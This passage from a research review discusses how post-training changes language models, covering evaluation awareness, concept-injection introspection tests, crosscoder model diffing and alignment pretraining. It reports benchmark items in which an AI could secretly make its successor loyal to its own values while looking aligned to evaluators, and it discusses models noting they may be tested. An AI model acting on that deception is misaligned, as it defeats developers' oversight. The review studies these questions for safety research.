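| SFT | 3.57 | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 2.27 | 0.23 | 3.70 | 0.13 |
| Think | 3.03 | 0.20 | 5.97 | 0.13 |

Base models almost never mentioned a test. SFT made such mentions more common, but the whole increase was in weak hints. Explicit mentions were slightly more common in the base models than after SFT, although these were only 10 and 16 answers out of 3,000. In a separate run in which the models always chose the most likely token, the base models made none.

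The rates also depend on the rating instructions. A looser version flagged 57% to 67% of the post-trained models' answers, compared with 9% and 15% for the base models. In most of the extra cases, the model reasoned about its assigned role or its instructions without referring to a test.

Training data explain much of the increase in mentions of testing after SFT. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the model 444 harmful or adversarial prompts at different stages of training. At the end of pretraining, its written reasoning mentioned a possible test about 1.2% of the time. They then examined 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers to these prompts, and 21% of those answers mentioned a possible test, so the model was learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's remarks about tests.

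DPO sharply reduced these mentions, and reinforcement learning then raised them by about half on average. The reduction is puzzling because 8% of the preferred answers in the DPO data mentioned a test and only 1.6% of the rejected ones did. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred answers that didn't mention a test. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that DPO trains the model on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it should have made mentions more common. Another reader noted that many of the remarks are about a user probing the model's limits, such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries". A model can suspect this without doubting that the conversation is real.

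### What a model represents and what it writes

Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between how test-like the probe scored a prompt and how often the model mentioned a test. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than for random directions. In the OLMo-3 base models, it was at most 0.05. If the probe detected the same thing that leads a model to mention a test, prompts with more test-like scores should have produced more mentions.

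These correlations look smaller than they are, because mentions are so rare. If a share $p$ of answers mention a test, even a perfect probe can reach a rank correlation of only about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.12 for the 7B base model, where $p$ is 0.5%, and 0.41 for the 32B Think model, where $p$ is 6.1%. The comparison with random directions is therefore better evidence of a weak relationship than the correlations themselves. All the prompts in this analysis also came from a benchmark, and a probe that separates tests from chats may not be able to rank tests by how obviously they are tests.

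Steering activations towards the "AI evaluator" side made the models mention tests at least somewhat more often at every stage, including in both base models. The effect grew with training in the 7B model but was largest before post-training in the 32B model. As with refusal, the direction may work partly by making certain words more likely. But the result shows that a base model's later layers can already turn this direction into remarks about a test, even though the model almost never makes them unprompted. An auditor who finds no such remarks therefore cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent the difference.

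## Can a base model report on its own internal states?

Base models do not reliably report changes to their own activations. When researchers ask a base model whether it detects an artificial change to its activations, it says yes about as often when there is no change as when there is one. Some post-trained models do much better, and in the one model that researchers followed through post-training, the improvement first appears at the DPO stage. This kind of self-knowledge differs from calibration and evaluation awareness because the question is about the activations themselves.

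### The concept-injection experiment

A model's description of its internal states is poor evidence about them by itself, because its training text is full of people describing their own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed a model's activations in a known way and checked whether its answer changed too. To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations on requests about other words.

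In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In injection trials, the researcher adds the bread direction while the model reads and answers this question. An answer counts as a success only if the model claims to detect an injected thought before it mentions bread. Otherwise, the steering could make the model write about bread, and the model could then infer from that odd word that a thought had been injected.

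At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection.

The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model claims to detect a thought, and the false positive rate is the same share in trials without an injection. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that the model can detect injections, because a model that answers yes 40% of the time regardless of injection would score 40% on both.

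Researchers call a positive difference "introspective awareness", a narrow term that doesn't imply consciousness. Others use "introspection" for different abilities, such as predicting one's own behaviour, which Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) test in *Me, Myself, and π*.

### Base models answer yes either way

Lindsey tried the experiment on several base models. Most had fairly high false positive rates, and none had more successes than false positives.

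*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the base and instruct versions of Gemma3-27B could detect injected concepts, using 500 concepts. The instruct model detected 38.2% of injections with no false positives. The base model claimed to detect an injection in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at all but the highest strength, and in 42.3% of trials without an injection.

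The two models detect injections at almost the same rate, but a simple calculation suggests that the base model lacks the instruct model's ability, rather than just being too ready to say yes. Suppose a model answers yes whenever some internal signal passes a threshold, and that an injection raises the signal on average. If the signal follows a bell curve and the instruct model's actual false positive rate is 1%, its 38% detection rate means that injections raise the signal by about two standard deviations. With the same signal and a threshold low enough to give the base model's 42% false positive rate, a model would detect about 96% of injections. The base model detects about 40%, so either it lacks the signal or its answers don't depend on it.

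A base model's answers may not depend on its internal states, because nothing in ordinary text ties what an AI in a story says about injected thoughts to the activations of the network generating the story. The instruct model shows a similar problem when it leaves its usual role. It made no false claims when the researchers removed the chat template or the speaker labels, but it did when they turned the conversation into a story or gave the speakers names like Alice and Bob.

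### The effect of DPO

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of training to find when the ability appears. The base and SFT models had high false positive rates and did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO model was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate.

They then ran their own training with 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public DPO data, starting from the SFT model except where the table states otherwise. The last column gives the percentage of injection trials in which the model both claimed detection and named the right concept.

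| Training | Detection minus false positives (points) | Detected and named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (official SFT model) | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 | 1.0 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6 |

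Training on the preferred answers alone did not help, and neither did training on pairs with scrambled preferences. A different training objective that also contrasts good answers with bad ones gave +14.3 points, so the contrast seems to matter more than the details of DPO. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since training on any one subject, including mathematics, code or multilingual text, gave a positive difference. For safety data alone, the difference was small and uncertain.

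The negative scores are odd, because they mean that an injection made the model less likely to claim detection. The scoring may explain part of this, because injections can garble a model's answers and the judge counted incoherent answers as not claiming detection. If a model answers yes 60% of the time without an injection, and an injection garbles a quarter of its answers, its detection rate falls to 45%, a difference of −15 points. The same effect could hide a small positive difference in a base model, which scoring only the coherent answers would reveal.

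DPO alone also does not explain the ability in Gemma. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the Gemma base model, the best result was +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's instruct model. Google's post-training must contribute something else, which the researchers could not identify.

### Evidence features and gates

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to trace detection in Gemma's instruct model and found a two-stage circuit. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, approximate the computation in part of a layer as a sum of features.

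The first stage consists of hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", features in the layers just after the injection that become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text.

The second stage is a much smaller group of "gates" in later layers, which push the model towards answering no. In ordinary web text, the most important gate is active just before an emphatic "no". Without an injection, the gates are active and the model denies detecting anything. An injection activates the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model can then answer yes.

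Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset up to 200 gates to their normal values during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting evidence carriers also reduced detection, but the researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to bring it down to 13.8%.

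In the base model, the main gate responded much less to injections, and no single layer meaningfully affected detection. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than merely eliciting an existing one.

The evidence that the circuit is absent from the base model is weaker than it looks. The transcoders were trained on the instruct model, so they could miss base-model features that do a similar job. The layer experiment tested which layers change how often the model detects injections. Because the base model's answers don't track injections, this experiment had little chance of finding anything and mostly repeats the behavioural result.

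### What do the assistants detect?

Injections may simply make the successful models more likely to say "yes", without the models detecting anything. Subtracting false positives does not rule this out, because the bias would appear only in injection trials.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength in Llama-3.1-8B, injections raised the model's preference for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question (a correlation of 0.999).

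In the larger models, a general bias towards answering "yes" does not seem to fully explain detection. Lindsey found that injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions, one at a time. For 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection. If detection depended only on a push towards "yes" along one direction, reversing the injection should have stopped it.

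Control questions that resemble the original question are a harder test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked Qwen3-235B whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, injections made it answer yes to this question as often as to the one about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts even more often at the better layers, so a bias specific to this kind of prompt explains only part of the effect.

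Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Stopping the injection before the model began to answer hardly changed how often it reported an injection, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Detecting that something is unusual therefore seems largely separate from naming it.

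Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) conclude in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that success in the original experiment may reflect general sensitivity to anomalies. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. The models still could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulations from injections when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer.

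In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is a form of introspection. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model which one, so a bias towards answering "yes" could not raise its score. Three instruct models chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that worked well. Injecting random directions of the same size gave results below chance, so the models were not responding to just any disturbance. One group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a position, and a smaller group in a later layer affected which position it reported.

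Much of this dispute is about what should count as introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, and even Lindsey's experiment tests that only indirectly. On either view, the ability researchers have shown in assistants is closer to detecting that something is abnormal than to identifying a particular thought.

### Can a base model sense the injection?

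The base model may fail because it cannot detect that something is unusual, or because it can detect this but has no reliable way to report it.

A high score on forced identification would not show that a model noticed an injected thought. In this test, which Macar and colleagues also ran on the Gemma base model, the researchers write the start of the answer, stating that the model detects an injected thought, and the model then names the concept. Adding a direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, whether or not anything in the network registers it as out of place. In the OLMo results, for example, the model trained only on preferred answers both claimed detection and named the right concept in 4.6% of injection trials, almost twice as often as the base model trained with DPO, yet its claims of detection did not help predict whether there had been an injection.

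The small amount of training is better evidence for the second reading. DPO on only 5,000 ordinary pairs, applied directly to the OLMo base model, produced some detection. The method did not teach the model to recognise injections, and it is hard to see how general preferences between answers could create that sensitivity from nothing. It seems more likely that the base model already had something like the evidence carriers, and that DPO added a firm default of "no" for them to override. Features that respond to interjections and abrupt transitions would help any model predict text. This explanation is compatible with Macar and colleagues' conclusion that the gates come from post-training, but they did not test it directly.

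A model's intermediate layers can also contain a signal that barely shows in its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and removed the injection before asking the model about it. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers, they found a strong "yes" signal that faded in the last few layers. Adding a document that explained how a model might introspect raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one.

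Some of that increase may not be specific to introspection, because injections also shifted the model's answers to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points. Still, the choice of prompt clearly matters. Macar and colleagues tested a range of prompts on instruct models, but they describe only one plain prompt layout for the base model.

Post-training can hide the signal. Deleting the refusal direction from Gemma's instruct model raised detection of injected thoughts from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Training an assistant to deny having thoughts apparently also teaches it to deny detecting injected ones. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the fading signal in Qwen, but also consider pretraining causes, such as the rarity of text in which an AI correctly reports its internal states. They propose running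 their experiment on base models to tell these explanations apart.

Asking a base model where the injection is would be an even simpler test. Hahami and colleagues list several sentences in a prompt, inject a concept into one of them, and end the prompt with an unfinished statement of which sentence contains it. A base model would only have to supply a number, so a habit of saying yes could not affect the result. Fine-tuning on this task raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6% to 60.6% (chance is 10%). So supervised training can teach a model to report injections when the examples target that skill, even though ordinary SFT did not.

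If a base model with no further training chose the right sentence well above chance, it would have access to information that it fails to use when asked a yes-or-no question. A score at chance would be less conclusive, since the model might not have understood the task. In that case, researchers could train a probe to distinguish injected from normal activations, using activations from several layers after the injection and at a later token, and test it on new concepts. They would also need controls with random directions and unusual prompts, because a probe could detect the effects of any large change to the activations.

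## What does post-training add that was not there before?

Post-training seems to add few entirely new features to a language model. Many of the new features researchers have identified concern how to respond to a user, such as whether to refuse, whether the user has said something false, or how long the answer should be. Most other features seem to carry over from the base model. However, current tools detect inherited features more easily than new ones, so researchers may be underestimating what post-training adds.

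Most experiments in earlier sections looked for a property the researchers chose, such as truth or malice, so they could miss changes nobody had thought to look for. Model diffing compares two models' features without requiring researchers to choose a property first.

### Using a base model's autoencoder on its chat version

If post-training replaced most of a model's features, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model should fail on the chat version. Researchers tested this in 2024 at a middle layer of Mistral-7B, training one autoencoder on the base model and another on the chat model with the same general text. They then replaced each model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error rose.

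| Autoencoder trained on | Applied to | Rise in prediction error | Variation captured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.12 | 68.1 |
| Chat | Base | 0.28 | 52.6 |
| Chat | Chat | 0.08 | 69.2 |
| Base | Chat | 0.10 | 60.9 |

All four increases are small compared with the increase of almost 9 from deleting the activations. The base model's autoencoder worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own autoencoder, although it captured less of the variation. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

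The method failed on fewer than 1% of activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The table excludes these activations, which are far larger than the rest. Transfer also failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

The chat autoencoder transferred worse than the base one, so post-training probably changed or weakened some old features rather than only adding new ones. If it had only added features, the chat autoencoder would still cover everything in the base model, while the base autoencoder would miss whatever was new. The averages can also hide new features, since one that is active only when someone asks for help with a crime would barely affect the error on general text.

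### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it reads both models' activations and produces a single list of feature strengths, $f_j$. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. Leaving out a constant term, the reconstructions are

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

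If a feature matters only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore score each feature by the lengths of its two directions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 0.1 scores 0.975. Features that score 0.9 or more count as chat-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.1 or below as base-only.

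*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) applied this method to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The usual kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 of its 73,728 features chat-only, but most of these were also present in the base model.

### Why the usual method finds false differences

The usual crosscoder uses an L1 penalty to keep most features inactive. For each feature, the penalty is the feature's strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two errors that this penalty can cause.

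One of them is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and the training loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 0.8 per unit of length. In the chat model, leaving the concept out adds 1² = 1 to the loss and including it adds 0.8, so training keeps it. In the base model, leaving it out adds 0.3² = 0.09 and including it adds 0.24, so the base direction shrinks to zero. The concept then looks chat-only although both models represent it.

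The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. If the concept has a strength of 1 and its direction in each model has a length of 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, with a combined penalty of 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2. Both options give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so training does not favour the shared feature.

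BatchTopK training avoids both problems by replacing the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, an average of 100 per token in this study. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. Splitting a shared concept also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the allowed active features instead of one.

To check the labels, the researchers measured how much each supposedly new feature's chat direction helped rebuild the original model's activations. They counted a "new" label as false if the feature's best-fitting strength in the original model was more than 0.6 times its strength in the fine-tuned model.

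| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: false (%) | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1 | 134 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5 | 97 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1 | 17 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after long RL | 59 | 98.3 | 0 | – |

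The count of 134 features in Gemma depends on the cut-off, so it is not a full count of what chat training added. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features, 301 had a ratio below 0.2, so they were nearly absent from the base model. Only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features had a ratio that low. BatchTopK, the better method, therefore found more real differences as well as fewer false ones.

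### What the new features respond to

Several of the surviving features concern refusal. One is strongly active when a user asks how to build a bomb. Another is inactive on that question but active when a user says they don't like French people. Minder and colleagues added each feature while the model processed a question about making cheese. Adding the first made the model decline, citing safety and the complexity of the process, before it talked about cheese. Adding the second made it warn against stereotypes before it talked about cheese.

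Other features respond to false claims by the user, requests with missing information, jokes, and requests for a summary, a rewrite or a detailed answer. One responds to questions that require current information. It is active on a question about today's gold price but not on one about what determines the price. Another is about four times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

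About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly at the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. To test how much these positions matter, the researchers put the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model and measured how much its predictions changed. Restoring the chat model's own activations only at the markers brought its predictions back at least as well as adding about 1,600 of the most chat-specific features.

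This fits the finding that a chat model's decision to refuse is clearest at these markers. It also makes it harder to tell which concepts are new. A base model has rarely or never seen the markers, so it probably represents little that is useful there. A concept it already represents elsewhere could therefore look chat-only just because the chat model now represents it at the markers.

### New features or old ones in new places?

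Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has become active in different situations. The feature for false claims, for example, could be either. Base models already represent whether simple statements are true, so post-training may have built a new feature that detects a user's mistake, or it may have made an existing signal active at the point where the assistant prepares its answer.

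Copying activations between models gives more direct evidence. Du and colleagues found that the base model's activations for facts almost always worked when copied into the post-trained model, while copying from the post-trained model to the base model often failed. The places where facts are stored also matched for 55 pairs of statements built from the fine-tuning data, so the match extends to facts that post-training covered.

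The copies may have failed because the two models' activations differ in size, not because the post-trained model represents facts in a new way. Minder and colleagues found that activations are larger in Gemma's chat model than in its base model. If the same is true of Llama, the copied activations may be too large for the base model's later layers to process correctly. Rescaling the activations before copying them would test this.

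In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep part of the base model's computation fixed and train a small set of features to supply only what fine-tuning changed, so they don't have to sort features into shared and new ones. They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Only about 9% of these features concerned reasoning, such as those that promote the word "Wait". About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to technical content.

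About 2.5% of the features were enough to explain the model's hesitation. Removing them more than halved the length of its answers, and accuracy did not fall on three of four tests. The hesitation depended largely on computation already in the base model. But Hu and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a change in what the model computes for some input whether the concept involved is new.

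### Does reinforcement learning add more?

Reinforcement learning is the stage most likely to add something not found in human text, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating examples. But most comparisons so far have found that it changes features less than SFT does.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained each of two Qwen base models on the same mathematical data, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning (RL). Using crosscoders, they found many features specific to the SFT models and few specific to the RL models. However, they trained the crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which can make a feature that two models share at different strengths look specific to one of them. If SFT changes the strength of more features than RL does, more features will be wrongly counted as specific to the SFT models.

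They also identified 50 features in the smaller model that seemed to explain why training on mathematics improved its answers on other subjects. Strengthening these features in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of the questions it had got wrong. On a test with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option is right a third of the time, so the result needs a comparison with strengthening random features.

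In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations from every stage of an RL run, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The run started from a small Qwen instruct model rather than a base model. RL mostly strengthened features for layout, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols. Adding these features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. But the score counted only answers in a set format, and accuracy without that requirement changed only modestly.

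After another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a separate test, Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that a Qwen base model had solved only after RL. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 without RL. RL had made these solutions more likely, but the problems were easy, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

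*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested whether making a base model favour its own likelier answers could replace RL. This did not consistently recover RL's gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, which suggests that it may not be a full replacement. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in RL but had one by the end, and argues that RL built them from scratch. However, the base model could already have had these features for other kinds of text, with RL putting them to use in mathematics. Checking whether they are active when the original base model runs on a large sample of web text would help to distinguish these explanations.

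The failure to find new features after long RL in the Qwen 1.5B reasoning model is also weaker evidence than it seems. Before the RL, the model had already learned to reason by training on another model's answers. The crosscoder also covered only a middle layer, and the size of feature changes can vary between layers. In Du, Tang and colleagues' experiment, the largest change in any feature was more than four times as great near the end of the network as in an early layer.

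### Are inherited features just easier to find?

Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find reused features even in a model that had learned many new ones. They call this bias toward what is easiest to find a streetlight effect.

The design of the tools adds to this bias. An autoencoder trained on a base model can only find inherited features. BatchTopK crosscoders are also trained on the chat model, but they still favour shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. Training favours this feature over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model. When they changed the method to remove this bias, it found more chat-only features, but most of the extra ones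 were false.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) measured the bias using artificial data with known answers. Of 2,048 concepts, 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every kind of crosscoder the paper tested learned these 102 later than the shared concepts. Reserving some features for each model recovered more of the unshared concepts, but usually also produced more false ones.

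The features that post-training adds are not always obscure. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe features, then tested how well the descriptions predicted where those features were active. By this measure, the most chat-specific BatchTopK features were about as easy to describe as the less specific ones.

That test covers only features the crosscoder found, though, and the crosscoder missed a lot. Over whole answers, using everything the crosscoder represented closed 59% of the gap between predictions made from base activations and the chat model's predictions. Using the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Some of that part may be inherited structure that the crosscoder captured badly, but any new structure that is hard to interpret would also be there.

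The bias can also run the other way. In the study of injected thoughts, tools trained on the instruct model could have missed an equivalent circuit in the base model. A fairer test would use post-training to teach a real model several invented concepts absent from its pretraining data, then count how many each tool finds.

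## Does changing the pretraining data change what the finished model is like?

Changing the pretraining data does change the finished model, at least on tests that resemble the added text. When about 1% of a small model's training data described well-behaved AI systems, the finished model chose the misaligned answer on 9% of test questions, compared with 34% without that text. In a larger model with more reinforcement learning, similar text made little consistent difference on tests that resembled the text less. Documents that explain a model's intended values have had broader effects, but later training can override those effects too.

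This research is called alignment pretraining. Its central concept is the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model predicts for a given persona. Web text includes films about murderous computers and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. If a base model learns from such text how AIs behave, then telling it that it is an AI could make misaligned behaviour more likely, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment.

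### An experiment with text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model on ordinary data. For the filtered model, they removed every document that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

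The test has 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor adopt the goals its developers specified, even if its own preferences are lost, or it can make the successor loyal to its own values while making it look aligned to evaluators.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, the researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Each score is an average over eight prompt layouts, half of which list the options in reverse order.

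The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Finished" means after identical SFT and DPO, with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Finished, article questions | Finished, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
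| Misaligned documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Doing both worked only slightly better than adding examples alone, and the resulting model made misaligned choices on 7.3% of the article questions after post-training.

Post-training did little to improve the model trained on aligned documents, and without the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, its rate rose from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the safety examples in post-training mostly concern users asking for dangerous help, while the test concerns AIs that deceive people or seek power. Training on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions did not noticeably change any model's rate.

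Training on the aligned documents slightly lowered the average score on seven capability tests, from 49% to 45%. Most of the drop came from two tests. On one of them, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the drop.

### Adding the documents late

Pretraining a model again from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to add such documents near the end. Tice and colleagues therefore trained some models on the documents only during midtraining, and others on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were synthetic. Both versions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the original models. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions.

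| Documents | When added | Base | Finished, no system prompt | Finished, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
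| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, adding aligned documents only during midtraining gave 81% of the benefit of adding them throughout. Without a system prompt, it gave only 49%. In both cases, the version trained on these documents last did almost as well as the version trained on them throughout, perhaps because the documents were more concentrated.

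The results for misaligned documents are harder to explain. Adding them late made the finished model more misaligned than the unfiltered one, as self-fulfilling misalignment predicts, but adding them throughout made it less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour represents that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If so, adding the documents late should have helped at least a little. The misalignment rate of the model trained on them throughout also fell sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of misaligned documents in its data stayed the same, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that.

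### What does the test measure?

A model that ignores the content of the questions scores 50%, whether it guesses or always picks the first option. The unfiltered base model's score of 44.7% is therefore close to chance. The score of 50.8% after adding misaligned documents does not show that the model predicts that AIs will misbehave, but the late versions' scores of 67% and 73% do.

Indifference could also explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. The unfiltered model's answers depended most on the order of the options, which pulls its score towards 50%. If a model that would otherwise choose the misaligned option 31% of the time answered a fifth of the questions by position alone, its score would rise to about 35%. That increase of about 4 points is probably too small to explain the whole 14-point gap.

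The filter is also a crude test of whether stories about bad AIs cause harm, because it removed favourable and neutral text too, including much of the technical writing on machine learning.

The strongest objection to the aligned-document result is that the researchers wrote the documents around the test questions. The model did just as well on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, and this partly answers the objection. But one model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks. The misaligned options are also easy to spot, since GPT-5.2 picked them 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model could do well by learning to choose whichever option defers to humans, without any change in how it would act during a long task.

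Similarity between the training documents and the test also seems to matter. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction, one of which added a kind AI companion to classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers note that stories devote many tokens to plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalise from stories about a loyal companion to a decision about its own successor.

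The baseline was also weak. The released version of OLMo-2 7B, a similar-sized model trained without these documents, made misaligned choices on only 7.7% of the article questions with the same prompt. Better ordinary training can therefore produce an equally good score, and adding the documents might help less in a model that has already had such training.

### Is it better to remove bad text or add good text?

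In 2023, Tomek Korbak and colleagues changed the pretraining data of models with about 100 million parameters to build in human preferences. These models produced less toxic text than models that had learned the preferences only in fine-tuning.

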